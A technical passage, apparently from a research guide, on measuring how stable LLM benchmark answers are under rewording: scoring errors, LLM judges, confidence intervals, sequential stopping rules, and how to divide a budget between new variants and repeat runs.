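The researchers left the fifth variant out of their measure of robustness, but on multiple-choice tests they still scored the other four by the first character of the model's response. On ARC-Challenge, the largest gap between the best and worst wordings of the prompt was 57 points. It occurred with a DeepSeek model trained to reason before it answers, so some of the gap may also come from the scoring method.

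A variant can unintentionally change the format of the reply. Liu and Meng (2026), in *Paraphrase-Induced Output-Mode Collapse*, rewrote each of 150 prompts in five ways and gave them to five compact models. Some of the original prompts asked for a bare label or a single choice. On rewritten versions of these, only about 22% of replies contained the correct label as a whole word. Liu and Meng report that the other 78% or so fell outside the set of allowed answers, usually because the model replied in conversational prose. Since the two figures add up to 100%, the second probably includes some replies that gave a wrong label.

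The 78% measures format failure, not lost knowledge. A reply that describes a film review as "glowing" instead of "positive" is correct in substance but fails the whole-word match. The variant may also be at fault, because prose is a reasonable reply when the rewording drops the request for a bare label. Liu and Meng found that task type predicted these failures better than model choice did.

Format failures can be concentrated in one model and one kind of variant. Karmakar and Chatterjee also asked models to state how confident they were, and tried to extract a number from each reply. For Mistral-7B on paraphrased prompts, they succeeded with only 0.2%, 0.6% and 4.6% of replies on three datasets. On three other kinds of variant, the rate ranged from 29% to 100%. The same could happen when extracting answers instead of confidence scores, and averaging over variants would then make a severe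 problem with one kind look like a moderate problem with all of them.

### Checking mathematics symbolically

For mathematical answers, a program can test whether two expressions are equal. *Probing Memes in LLMs* (2026) uses Math-Verify, which converts the model's answer and the answer key into algebraic expressions and compares them, so 1/2 and 2/4 count as the same answer.

The program still has to find the answer in the reply. If there is no marker such as "final answer", it may mistake a number in the working for the answer. *Probing Memes in LLMs* checked every item by hand and found no such errors. The risk is probably higher for a variant that makes the model write longer working, since that contains more numbers.

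### Using a language model to mark the answers

LLM judges can compare a reply with the answer key, just as they compared questions in the earlier sections. The *EuroLLM-22B* results show that they handle synonyms and unusual formatting well. Their most dangerous error in a stability test is accepting wrong answers.

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026) tested ten models in six languages and checked an open 14-billion-parameter judge against human reviewers (*Disentangling Question, Response, and Verifier Languages in Multilingual P(True) Self-Evaluation*). On multiple-choice questions, the judge marked 66% of replies correct, while the reviewers marked only 38% correct. This was partly because the reviewers were stricter and rejected correct options with a wrong justification. But out of about 300 replies, the judge also accepted 55 that had picked the wrong option. A program that only extracted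 the letter agreed with the reviewers about the option 98% of the time.

Scoring with this judge would have hidden most of a real difference between languages. When Yeom and colleagues scored replies by the extracted letter, models were 19.8 points more accurate on English questions than on Hindi ones, but when the judge scored them, the gap was 3.8 points. The judge accepted 47% of the replies that the reviewers rejected and missed few of the correct ones. If its error rates had been the same in both languages, the gap would have shrunk by about half. It shrank by four-fifths, which suggests that the judge was more lenient on the Hindi questions. On two free-text benchmarks, the same judge was too strict, and the share of replies it marked correct was 6–8 points lower than the reviewers' share.

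Other judges do much better. *Judge's Verdict* (2025) tested 54 of them, and 27 agreed with human annotators about as well as the annotators agreed with one another.

Judges are also sensitive to wording. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4.1-mini two equivalent instructions for choosing the better of two replies. GPT-4o-mini's majority choice was the same under both instructions on eight of ten questions, and GPT-4.1-mini's was the same on seven. The sample is tiny, and choosing the better reply is less clear-cut than checking an answer against a key, but the result is a good reason to settle on one judge prompt before scoring begins.

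### How much sensitivity is an artefact of scoring?

Hua and colleagues argue that much of the sensitivity that earlier studies reported comes from scoring errors rather than from the models. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates each, and compared rule-based scoring with an LLM judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Their most striking result comes from ARC-Challenge, where the rule-based score was the log-likelihood of the options. Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. (The paper also gives the range under the judge as 0.17, which is impossible with so small a standard deviation over 12 templates. It is probably a misprint for 0.017.)

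Guessing among four options gives 25% accuracy, so under some templates the rule-based score had probably stopped measuring the model's answers. Three or four templates at 25% and the rest at 90% would produce roughly the reported standard deviation. Four of the 12 templates number the options instead of lettering them, and the scoring may have failed on those.

The ranking of the models also became steadier. The first two columns of numbers below give the average rank correlation between templates (1 means identical rankings). The last two come from human scoring of one model's replies to 50 questions per benchmark:

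| Benchmark | Rank correlation, rules | Rank correlation, judge | Items scored alike under all 12 templates | Variance due to template |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% | 23% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% | 28% |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% | 33% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% | 27% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% | 21% |
| SimpleQA | – | 0.81 | 88% | 21% |

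The correlations in the first three rows are for the same four open models under both methods. Hua and colleagues' main figures for the judge on these benchmarks are higher, from 0.90 to 0.95, but those figures also include three commercial models. On ARC-Challenge, at least, the commercial models score well above the open ones, which makes the ranking easier to reproduce. On MATH, the rules already included symbolic checking and did as well as the judge.

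These results show that poor scoring can greatly exaggerate sensitivity, but they don't show that the models' answers are stable. By human scoring, only 73% of items had the same result under every template, and that counts items the model always got wrong. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, the figure was 52%, with a wide 95% interval (39–65%) because there were only 50 questions.

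Requiring agreement under all 12 templates is demanding, since an item with θ = 0.95 would fail 46% of the time. The last column doesn't have this problem because it comes from Fleiss's κ, which Hua and colleagues use to measure agreement between templates. For right-or-wrong results, 1 − κ is the within-item share of the variance, the same quantity that Srikanth and colleagues use for paraphrases. Hua and colleagues' κ values mean that the template accounts for between a fifth and a third of the variance within each benchmark, although they treat a κ above 0.6 as strong evidence that correctness hardly depends on the template.

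Here too, gains and losses on individual items can cancel in the average. Suppose that on a benchmark of 1,000 items, 14% are coin tosses under each template and the rest never change. The standard deviation of accuracy across templates would be

√(140 × 0.25) / 1,000 ≈ 0.006.

That is close to the 0.005 that Hua and colleagues found for Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge, where 14% of the human-scored items changed. Their claim that sensitivity is largely an artefact therefore holds much better for benchmark averages than for single items. On GPQA-Diamond, even the ranking of the four open models remained unstable when the judge scored the answers.

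The study also varied only the templates, not the questions. The templates differed in their instructions, option labels and requested format, and on MATH also in their worked examples. Scoring errors may well explain some of the ranking reversals that Mizrahi and colleagues found when they reworded instructions. How much such errors contribute to reversals when evaluators reword the questions is still an open question.

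In *When Format Changes Meaning*, Kang, Baek and colleagues found that small format changes altered the predictions of even models as strong as GPT-4o. They traced such differences to unstable internal representations, which a scoring program cannot affect.

A judge can make a model look more sensitive to rewording than it is. When Gemini 2.0 Flash judged its own answers on ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation of its scores across templates was 0.020, compared with 0.005 when GPT-4o-mini judged the same answers.

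### A scoring procedure

Some scoring errors are easier to prevent than to correct. Unless the test varies the instruction, the evaluator should reword only the question and attach the same format request to every variant. The answer key should list acceptable alternatives, such as "Warszawa" for "Warsaw". When Janeiro and colleagues added alternatives to the keys of two free-text benchmarks, accuracy mostly rose, although they changed the prompts at the same time.

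The best scorer depends on the type of answer:

| Type of answer | Scorer to try first | Error to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Option letter | Pattern, then an LLM if no letter is found | A stray letter, or a correct answer in prose |
| Number or formula | Symbolic check | A number taken from the working |
| Name or short phrase | List of accepted answers, then an LLM judge | A near miss accepted as correct |
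| No written reply | Log-likelihood of each option | A familiar phrasing preferred to a correct one |

*Promptception* (2025) uses the two-stage method in the first row, and GPT-4o mini infers the intended option only when the pattern fails. Variants that produce more prose will go to the LLM more often, so the evaluator should check both stages for errors. For models that reason first, a good alternative is Karmakar and Chatterjee's method of requesting a single letter afterwards. Molfese and colleagues found that strict format requirements make answers easier to extract but can harm reasoning. Requesting the letter after the reasoning should avoid that harm.

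The scorer should mark each reply without seeing the variant that produced it. An LLM judge can be given only the original question, the accepted answers and the reply. Identical replies to the same item should automatically get identical marks. If the test shuffles the options, the program must first convert each letter back to the text of its option. A few replies, such as "the second one", can't be understood without seeing the variant, and a person can mark those.

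Replies with no recognisable answer need their own category, reported for each kind of variant. If k of n replies are correct and u are unreadable, the estimate of θ lies between k/n and (k + u)/n. With six correct, two wrong and two unreadable, the range is 0.6 to 0.8. Yeom and colleagues found no option in 1.5% of multiple-choice replies. The rate stayed between 0.9% and 2.3% for every question language, which is far too low to explain a 20-point gap. Refusals should also have a separate category, because a model that declines to answer has not made a formatting mistake.

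Finally, people should check a sample of apparent *flips*, items that the scorer marked right on one variant and wrong on another. They should also check a sample of items that appear stable, since a lenient judge hides flips. Suppose 240 of 1,000 items appear to flip. They check 60 of these and find 15 scoring errors, then check 60 of the other 760 and find three hidden flips. Scaling up gives 180 real flips in the first group and 38 in the second, or about 218 in total.

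As in an audit of variants, the readers shouldn't know which variant produced an answer or how it was marked automatically. Yeom and colleagues' reviewers didn't know which model had written a reply or what the judge had decided, and they locked their ratings before anyone compared them with the judge's decisions. If the readers confirm a flip, the answer really changed, though decoding noise or a defective variant may still have caused it.

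## How many rewordings one question needs

The estimate of θ = 0.6 for the Marie Curie item rests on only five wordings. Five others from the same population could easily have produced two correct answers, or five. If the evaluator draws n variants independently and runs each one once, each answer is correct with probability θ, and the chance of exactly k correct answers is

P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] · θᵏ (1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

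A confidence interval gives the range of θ values that could plausibly have produced k. A 95% method should give an interval that contains the true θ in 95% of tests. The share of tests in which it actually does is the method's *coverage*.

### Why the textbook interval fails for stable items

The textbook interval assumes that the error in k/n follows a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve:

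k/n ± 1.96 √[(k/n)(1 − k/n) / n].

For five correct answers out of five, the formula gives a margin of error of zero, which wrongly implies that five answers can prove perfect stability. For nine out of ten, it gives an impossible upper limit of 1.09. The formula is unreliable here because it estimates the spread from the sample itself, and a sample from a very stable item often contains no failures.

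Using more variants doesn't reliably fix this. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, calculated the coverage exactly and found that it rises and falls as the number of draws increases. At θ = 0.5 it is 95.1% with 17 draws but 91.9% with 40. At θ = 0.005 it is 94.5% with 591 draws but 79.2% with 592, and by symmetry the same is true at θ = 0.995.

Three other intervals do better. The *Clopper–Pearson* interval uses the binomial formula directly. Its lower limit is the θ at which k or more correct answers would have a probability of 2.5%, and its upper limit is the θ at which k or fewer would have that probability. Its coverage never falls below 95% but is often well above it, so the interval is wider than necessary.

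The *Wilson* interval, whose formula is given with the audits of variants, also uses the bell curve but calculates the spread from each candidate value of θ instead of from k/n. The *Jeffreys* interval is Bayesian. It updates a standard prior distribution for θ, Beta(½, ½), with the answers to get Beta(k + ½, n − k + ½), then takes the middle 95% of that distribution, except that the upper limit is set to 1 if every answer is correct.

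| Correct answers | Textbook | Wilson | Jeffreys | Clopper–Pearson |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 5 | 0.17–1.03 | 0.23–0.88 | 0.21–0.91 | 0.15–0.95 |
| 5 of 5 | 1.00–1.00 | 0.57–1.00 | 0.62–1.00 | 0.48–1.00 |
| 9 of 10 | 0.71–1.09 | 0.60–0.98 | 0.62–0.99 | 0.55–1.00 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.77–1.03 | 0.70–0.97 | 0.72–0.98 | 0.68–0.99 |

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, compared interval methods on simulated test results with 3, 10, 30 and 100 answers. Even with 100 answers, the textbook 95% interval covered the true value only 92.5% of the time. The bootstrap, which resamples the observed answers, was also poorly calibrated on small samples. If all five observed answers are correct, for example, every resample will be all correct too. The Wilson interval and a Bayesian interval much like Jeffreys's stayed close to their stated coverage.

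Brown and colleagues recommend Wilson or Jeffreys intervals for up to 40 draws and call Clopper–Pearson wastefully conservative. That is good advice on average over all values of θ, but Wilson intervals can miss θ too often when it is just below 1, as it is for very stable items. For an item with θ = 0.983 and ten variants, a single failure gives a Wilson interval that ends at 0.982, just below the true value. The interval therefore covers θ only if all ten answers are correct, which happens 84% of the time. Wilson is a sensible way to describe an item, but Clopper–Pearson is safer for claiming that θ exceeds a high threshold.

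### When every answer is correct

If all n answers are correct, the evaluator mostly wants to know how low θ could still be. The arithmetic is the same as for an audit that finds no faulty variants. Setting θⁿ, the chance of n correct answers out of n, equal to 5% gives the one-sided 95% lower bound:

θ ≥ 0.05^(1/n).

The bound is 0.55 for five correct answers, 0.74 for ten and 0.86 for twenty. For about 30 or more answers, 1 − 3/n is a good approximation.

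Turning the formula round gives the number of correct answers in a row that would support a given claim, n = log 0.05 / log θ, rounded up. The table also shows how many variants the evaluator needs if the plan allows one or two failures:

| Claim | No failures allowed | One allowed | Two allowed | Chance that an item with θ = 0.99 passes with no failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| θ is at least 0.8 | 14 | 22 | 30 | 87% |
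| θ is at least 0.9 | 29 | 46 | 61 | 75% |
| θ is at least 0.95 | 59 | 93 | 124 | 55% |
| θ is at least 0.99 | 299 | 473 | 628 | 5% |

The last column shows the drawback of allowing no failures. An item with θ = 0.99 easily meets the 0.95 standard, but it will fail at least one of 59 variants nearly half the time. Allowing one or two failures makes the test fairer to good items, provided the evaluator chooses the number before seeing any answers.

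### What "five out of five" lets through

Many studies calculate strict accuracy from about five rewordings. Items with quite different stabilities pass such a test:

| True θ | Passes 5 of 5 | Passes 10 of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3% | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 33% | 11% |
| 0.9 | 59% | 35% |
| 0.95 | 77% | 60% |
| 0.99 | 95% | 90% |

The share of passing items that are fragile depends on how θ varies across items. In a benchmark with 500 items at θ = 0.99, 300 at 0.8 and 200 at 0.5, about 580 would pass if each item had five variants, and 18% of those would have a θ of 0.8 or less. With ten variants, about 485 would pass, and that share would fall to 7%.

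*On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* also provides direct evidence that five paraphrases don't exhaust a model's range of answers. The models tested kept producing new answers as the number of paraphrases rose from none to five. Adding the paraphrases in reverse order gave almost the same curve, so a few odd paraphrases at the end of the list did not cause the increase.

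### Estimating θ to within a margin

An evaluator may want to estimate θ itself, not just show that it is high. For a margin of ±w, the number of variants is about

n = 1.96² · θ(1 − θ) / w².

| If θ is about | Variants for ±0.1 | Variants for ±0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 97 | 385 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 246 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 139 |

Halving the margin takes four times as many variants. Because θ is unknown in advance, the first row is the safe one to plan with. The formula comes from the textbook interval, which is adequate for planning near θ = 0.5, where the Wilson interval needs 93 and 381 variants. With five variants, the margin at θ = 0.5 is ±0.44, which is little better than no estimate.

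At 97 variants per item, evaluators would have to write, check and run 97,000 questions for a 1,000-item benchmark. Few have the resources to do that, so methods for whole benchmarks use results from one item to help estimate results on another.

### Stopping early on clear items

An item that fails its first three variants is clearly not very stable, so testing another 26 would be wasteful. The simplest way to avoid this is to plan for 29 variants and stop at the first failure. This needs no statistical correction, because stopping early can never make an item pass. An item with θ = 0.8 would use five variants on average, and one with θ = 0.5 two.

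Abraham Wald's *sequential probability ratio test*, from the 1940s, can stop early in either direction. The evaluator picks two values of θ to tell apart, say 0.95 (stable) and 0.7 (fragile), and keeps a running score. Each answer adds the logarithm of how much more likely it is under the first value than under the second:

- a correct answer adds log(0.95 / 0.7) = 0.31
- a wrong answer adds log(0.05 / 0.3) = −1.79

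For error rates of about 5% each way, testing stops when the score reaches log(0.95 / 0.05) = 2.94 in either direction. Ten correct answers in a row are then enough to call the item stable, and two failures among the first four variants to call it fragile. After a single failure, the item needs 16 correct answers instead of 10 to be called stable.

This test takes about 15 variants on average when θ is 0.95 and about 10 when it is 0.7. A fixed-size test with the same error limits needs 24. Items with θ between the two values can end up in either category, sometimes after many variants, so it is wise to cap the number of variants and label items still unresolved at the cap as undecided.

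An evaluator can't rely on an ordinary 95% interval if they recalculate it after every answer and stop when it looks good. Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) explain in *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing* that acting on repeated looks at the data makes the usual interpretation of such intervals invalid, because each look is another chance to be misled. With five evenly spaced looks, an error rate of 5% becomes about 14%.

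Arviv and colleagues correct for this with a method from clinical trials, which applies a stricter cutoff each time the results are checked. For five checks, the 1.96 in the usual formula becomes about 2.41. One of their stopping rules ends a test once the score is confidently above or below a threshold, which is the decision a stability test needs. But their method relies on the bell curve and on batches of about 100 answers, so it suits a benchmark score better than 20 variants of one question.

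Other tools for repeated sampling are less careful about when they stop. Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, describes rerunning the same programming prompt until the Wilson interval is narrow enough, for example 0.10 wide, which takes 35 runs if every answer is correct. The procedure recalculates the interval after each run without correcting for the repeated checks. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) warns that an interval designed for a fixed sample can lose its guaranteed coverage when the stopping point depends on the data. The loss of coverage is probably small when the stopping rule depends only on width, and larger when testing stops as soon as the interval clears a threshold.

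A *confidence sequence* solves the problem completely. It gives an interval for each n, wide enough that every interval contains θ with 95% probability overall, so the evaluator can stop at any time for any reason. However, it can require many more answers. *Chance-Constrained Inference for Hallucination Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026) uses a general-purpose formula of this kind to decide whether a model's failure rate on one prompt is acceptable. With that formula, showing that θ is at least 0.9 would take 296 correct answers in a row, compared with 29 in a test whose sample size is fixed in advance.

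A formula designed for right-or-wrong answers does much better. It compares the probability of the results at θ₀, the threshold, with their average probability over all values of θ. If all n answers so far are correct, the evaluator can stop once (n + 1)θ₀ⁿ is at most 0.05. For θ₀ = 0.9, this takes 69 answers.

*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that stops sampling each item, and each group of items, once a Bayesian interval is narrow enough. In nine tests with about 200 items and ten runs per item, it would have saved 57–97% of the runs and changed the overall score by an average of only 0.006 on a 0-to-1 scale. Those savings apply to benchmark averages, since ten runs could not have estimated any single item's θ to within the tool's target of ±0.025.

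The tool also samples more cautiously when success is very rare, because one success may reveal a dangerous ability. In a stability test, the rare and important event is a failure. Coding wrong answers as 1 and correct ones as 0 would make the tool sample more cautiously when failures are very rare.

### Finding rare failures

Measuring very high stability by random sampling takes many runs because almost every answer is correct. Estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 with a standard error a tenth that size takes about ten million runs. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, reduced the number of runs needed by testing more often where failures are likely.

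One study used nine school maths problems with slots for names and numbers, and generated about 100,000 versions of each problem. It ran three small models several times on each version and counted a failure when a model's majority answer was wrong. Failures were concentrated on a few slot values. In a problem about a juggler, for example, 82% of one model's failures came from versions in which 2/7 of the golf balls were blue.

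Their method starts with random versions, finds the ones that fail, raises the probability of the values those versions share, and repeats. It then corrects for the biased sampling by weighting each result by P/Q, where P is the version's probability in the original population and Q its probability in the biased sample.

The same idea could work for wordings. Suppose that 1% of a variant population uses an unusual construction on which a model fails half the time, and that the model fails on 1 in 10,000 of the rest. The overall failure rate is then about 0.51%. An evaluator could spend half the runs on the unusual construction, weight each failure there by 0.01/0.5 = 0.02, and weight each failure elsewhere by 0.99/0.5 = 1.98. The estimate would still be right on average and would need about one-nineteenth as many runs for the same precision.

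Kim and colleagues' largest saving was a factor of 156, for Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite on one problem. For another model and problem, the factor rose from 3.7 with majority votes over four runs to 16 with votes over sixteen, because voting removes random errors and leaves the failures that recur. On one problem, they estimated failure rates of 0.025% for gpt-oss-20b and 0.061% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Both models would probably have scored perfectly on a test of a few hundred versions.

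Applying this method to rewordings requires the probability of every wording, which only templates supply. Kim and colleagues varied names and numbers, not phrasing, so nobody yet knows whether failures caused by wording cluster as strongly. If they don't, or if the search misses a cluster, biased sampling helps little and can make the failure rate look too low.

### When 20 variants count as nine

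All the sample sizes so far assume that the variants are independent. Variants from the same generator, template or list often resemble one another, so a model that fails on one is more likely to fail on the others.

Suppose that n variants come in groups of m, and that ρ is the correlation between two results in the same group. Variants from different groups are independent. Each answer has variance θ(1 − θ), and each shares a covariance of ρθ(1 − θ) with the m − 1 others in its group. Adding these up and dividing by n² gives the variance of the estimate:

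Var(k/n) = [θ(1 − θ) / n] · [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

The second bracket is how much the correlation inflates the variance. Independent variants would give the same variance if there were only

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ].

Twenty variants in four groups of five, with ρ = 0.3, therefore provide as much information as about nine independent ones (20/2.2). If the model gets 18 of the 20 right, adjusting for this correlation widens the Wilson interval from 0.70–0.97 to about 0.58–0.98. If it gets all 20 right, the adjustment reduces the lower bound from 0.86 to about 0.72.

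Making the groups larger helps less and less. With four groups and ρ = 0.3, the effective number can never exceed 4/0.3, or about 13, even if each group has a thousand variants. Twenty variants from twenty separate groups would be worth the full 20. It is therefore better to add generators, templates or separate calls than to request longer lists. (A list of deliberately varied versions can have a negative ρ, and its effective number is then higher than n.)

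Estimating ρ is difficult because four groups provide very little information about how similar their members are. Statisticians often use *clustered standard errors*, which estimate the correlation from the data. Bowyer and colleagues found that intervals based on these errors also had the wrong coverage on small samples, and they recommend a Bayesian model that represents the groups explicitly. When every answer is correct, the clustered standard error is zero, just like the ordinary one. An evaluator can estimate ρ by pooling many items, or assume a few plausible values and report how much the interval changes.

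### New wordings or repeat runs?

With 100 runs, an evaluator could test 100 variants once each, or 20 variants five times each to average out some of the decoding noise.

Recall that c(v) is the chance that the model answers variant v correctly, and that θ is its average over the population. Let W be the variance of c(v) between variants, which is the effect of wording. Let D be the average of c(v)(1 − c(v)), which is the decoding noise. By the law of total variance, W + D = θ(1 − θ). With k independent variants run m times each, the estimate of θ has variance

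W/k + D/(km).

More repeats shrink only the second term, but more variants shrink both. If the total budget is B = km runs, the formula becomes

(mW + D) / B,

which rises with m whenever wording has any effect. The most precise estimate of θ therefore comes from running every variant once. The table shows this for an item with θ = 0.8, W = 0.10 and D = 0.06:

| Variants | Runs of each | Standard error of θ |
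|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 0.04 |
| 50 | 2 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 5 | 0.07 |
| 10 | 10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.32 |

Repeat runs are an extreme case of similar variants. The effective-number formula gives the same answers if each variant is treated as a group and ρ = W/(W + D).

*Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) derives a similar formula for dividing calls between benchmark items and repeats. Adding items reduces the variance from differences between items, while adding repeats reduces only the noise of the calls.

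*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) compared ways to spend a fixed budget on MMLU. Asking each question three times with a single prompt gave 1.6 to 2.4 times as much error as spending the same budget on more questions first and then on more prompts. Differences between prompts accounted for only 2.7% of the variance in the average score for the whole benchmark, but this doesn't show that individual answers were stable. For a single item, there are no more questions to add, so new wordings are the best use of the budget.

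The argument changes if a new variant costs much more than a run, for example because people have to check it. If writing and checking a variant costs as much as *a* runs, the best number of repeats is

m = √(aD / W).

With a = 20 and the values above, that is three or four runs per variant.

Evaluators also need repeats to find out why answers vary, and two runs per variant are enough. Two runs of the same text disagree with an average probability of 2D, where D is the variance from decoding. Two different variants disagree with probability 2(W + D), where W is the variance from wording. If identical texts disagree 12% of the time and different variants 32%, then D is 0.06, W is 0.10, and decoding noise accounts for three-eighths of the variation. Both percentages are very uncertain for one item, so they are more useful when pooled over many. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025)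 makes a similar split for benchmark scores by asking each question again with a new random seed.

A model's output can vary far more across rewordings than across repeated calls with the same wording. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) tested models that use images of a robot to score its progress on a written instruction. For 300 pairs of robot recordings and instructions, the standard deviation of a model's scores averaged 0.09 across ten identical calls and 0.52 across paraphrases of the instruction. The variance across paraphrases was about 33 times as large, so repeating calls would have added almost nothing to an estimate of the average score. These were graded scores of robot behaviour, however, and the ratio could be quite different for right-or-wrong answers to questions.

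### How much answers change when the wording doesn't

Most of the evidence on repeat runs comes from studies that never varied the wording. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model received each request 20 times, with five random seeds at each of four temperatures (settings for how randomly it picks its words). An LLM judge decided whether the model refused, partly complied or complied.

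Depending on the model, 18–28% of requests received different labels across the 20 runs. At a temperature of 1, the labels changed for 13–24% of requests across the five seeds. At a temperature of 0, which should make a model deterministic, they still changed for 5–12%.

The replies themselves varied at temperature 0. Llama 3.1 8B gave exactly the same reply with all five seeds for 73% of requests, but Qwen 2.5 7B did so for only 18%. Larsen attributes the variation to tiny rounding differences in how graphics processors run many requests together. The judge also gave mixed labels to 9 of the 154 requests for which Qwen's five replies were identical, so at least 9 of Qwen's 81 apparent changes at temperature 0 came from the judge.

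When a rewording test runs each variant only once at temperature 0, some changed answers may be due to decoding noise rather than the wording. According to Messing's summary, Yuan and colleagues found that differences in computing infrastructure alone made accuracy vary at temperature 0, with a standard deviation of up to nine percentage points.

Larsen also calculated how many runs are enough. For Llama, one run matched the majority label of all 20 runs 92.5% of the time, three runs 95.1% and ten runs 97.8%. Larsen recommends at least three runs per request when mixing temperatures, and ten for important decisions. These agreement rates are somewhat inflated because the smaller samples came from the same 20 runs that defined the majority.

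Three runs may be enough to find the majority label, but they are far too few to measure stability. Items with θ = 0.6 and θ = 1 have the same majority answer but differ in stability. The study also measured refusals rather than correctness, and its three labels allowed more changes than a right-or-wrong score would. When Larsen merged partial compliance with refusal, the average share of requests with a changed label fell from 25% to 11%.

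A second safety study, *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026), found that estimates of a prompt's failure rate stabilized after about 20 to 50 runs, but estimates from that many runs are still imprecise. At a failure rate of one half, the margin of error is ±0.22 with 20 runs and ±0.14 with 50. Even if all 50 runs succeed, the failure rate could be almost 6%.

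In *One Run Is Not Enough*, Ni, Evkaya and de Carvalho (2026) ran GPT-4o 100 times at temperature 1 on each of 41 university data science questions. They scored each reply for finishing the task, for accuracy and for whether its code ran, then scaled the standard deviation so that 1 means an even split between complete success and complete failure. For data preparation, the scaled deviation was 0 on easy questions, 0.66 on medium ones and 0.81 on hard ones. It reached 0.99 on medium questions about charts and 1.00 on hard questions about predictive models, so a single run on those was about as likely to fail as to succeed. GPT-4o is an old model, and some of this variation comes from code that failed to run rather than from wrong answers.

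On questions like these, two wordings would disagree about half the time even if wording had no effect. If the evaluator reran the original text as many times as the variants, they would see this baseline disagreement and how much of the remaining variation wording could explain.

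## Estimating stability across a whole benchmark

Estimating a measure across a whole benchmark takes far fewer variants per item than the 97 needed to estimate a single θ to within 0.1, because errors on different items partly cancel. Average accuracy requires one variant per item, and consistency requires at least two. The value of strict accuracy changes with the number of variants per item.

### More items or more variants?

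Suppose that the evaluator draws N items from a large supply of similar questions and tests each one on n independent variants. The estimated average accuracy then has variance

Var(θ)/N + E[θ(1 − θ)]/(Nn).

The first term comes from which items were drawn, and the second comes from which wordings were drawn. Adding variants shrinks only the second term, but adding items shrinks both.

Two imaginary models show how much this matters. Both have 80% average accuracy, and their θ values follow *beta distributions*, a standard family of distributions between 0 and 1 with two shape parameters, a and b, and mean a/(a + b). The *even* model follows Beta(8, 2), so about 70% of its items have θ between 0.6 and 0.9. The *uneven* model follows Beta(0.8, 0.2). It has θ above 0.9 on about 60% of items, but below 0.5 on 17%. With 5,000 runs to spend, the standard error of average accuracy, in percentage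 points, is:

| Items | Variants of each | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 1,000 | 5 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| 500 | 10 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| 100 | 50 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

Using one variant per item is best for both models, but the evaluator can't tell the models apart that way, as with Models A and B earlier. The evaluator needs at least two variants of the same item, and usually several, to separate differences between items from the effects of wording.

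The formula changes in two common situations. If the claim concerns only the items in the benchmark and the evaluator tests all of them, the first term disappears. If every item shares the same few instruction wordings, a wording that happens to lower scores can lower them on all items at once. This adds a third term, the variance between instructions divided by the number of instructions. Adding items does not reduce this term.

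### Strict accuracy falls as variants are added

Every extra variant is another chance to fail, so strict accuracy falls as the test grows even though the model stays the same. Its expected value is E[θⁿ], which for a beta distribution is

a/(a + b) × (a + 1)/(a + b + 1) × … × (a + n − 1)/(a + b + n − 1).

For the even model and five variants, this is 8/10 × 9/11 × 10/12 × 11/13 × 12/14, or 40%.

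| Variants | Even model | Uneven model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 80% |
| 2 | 65% | 72% |
| 5 | 40% | 61% |
| 10 | 21% | 54% |
| 20 | 9% | 47% |
| 50 | 2% | 39% |

A reader who saw 40% in one paper and 21% in another might conclude that the second model was much more fragile, when both figures describe the same model. Strict scores with different numbers of variants therefore can't be compared. Nor is there a fixed conversion between them, because going from five variants to ten halves the even model's score but takes only seven points off the uneven model's. (Defective variants make the fall steeper, since one of them can fail a perfectly stable item.)

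The number of variants can also change which model scores higher. A third model, with θ following Beta(0.75, 0.25), has an average accuracy of 75%. Its strict accuracy is five points below the even model's with one variant, level with two, and higher with five (54% to 40%). A fair comparison of strict accuracy at one value of n may not hold at another, so the whole curve is worth publishing.

### Comparing strict scores at a common number

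If one study used ten variants per item and another used five, the evaluator can estimate what the first would have found with five. For an item with k correct answers out of n, the unbiased estimate of θᵐ, for any m up to n, is

C(k, m) / C(n, m),

where C(k, m) is the number of ways to choose m things from k, and is zero if k is less than m. The formula gives the share of all possible sets of m variants that the model got entirely right. With nine correct out of ten and m = 5, it is 126/252, or exactly one half, because half of the sets of five leave out the one failure. Averaging over items gives strict accuracy at m variants.

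This estimator comes from *τ-bench* (2024), a benchmark for customer-service AI agents, where it estimates the chance that an agent succeeds in all m independent attempts at the same task. It also applies to rewordings if the variants are drawn independently from one population.

The simpler formula (k/n)ᵐ gives estimates that are too high on average. For the same item, it gives 0.59 instead of 0.50. For the even model with ten variants per item, it would put strict accuracy at five variants at 46%, when the true value is 40%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) explains that the unbiased estimator draws m distinct runs, while the simpler formula draws with replacement and so can count one success several times.

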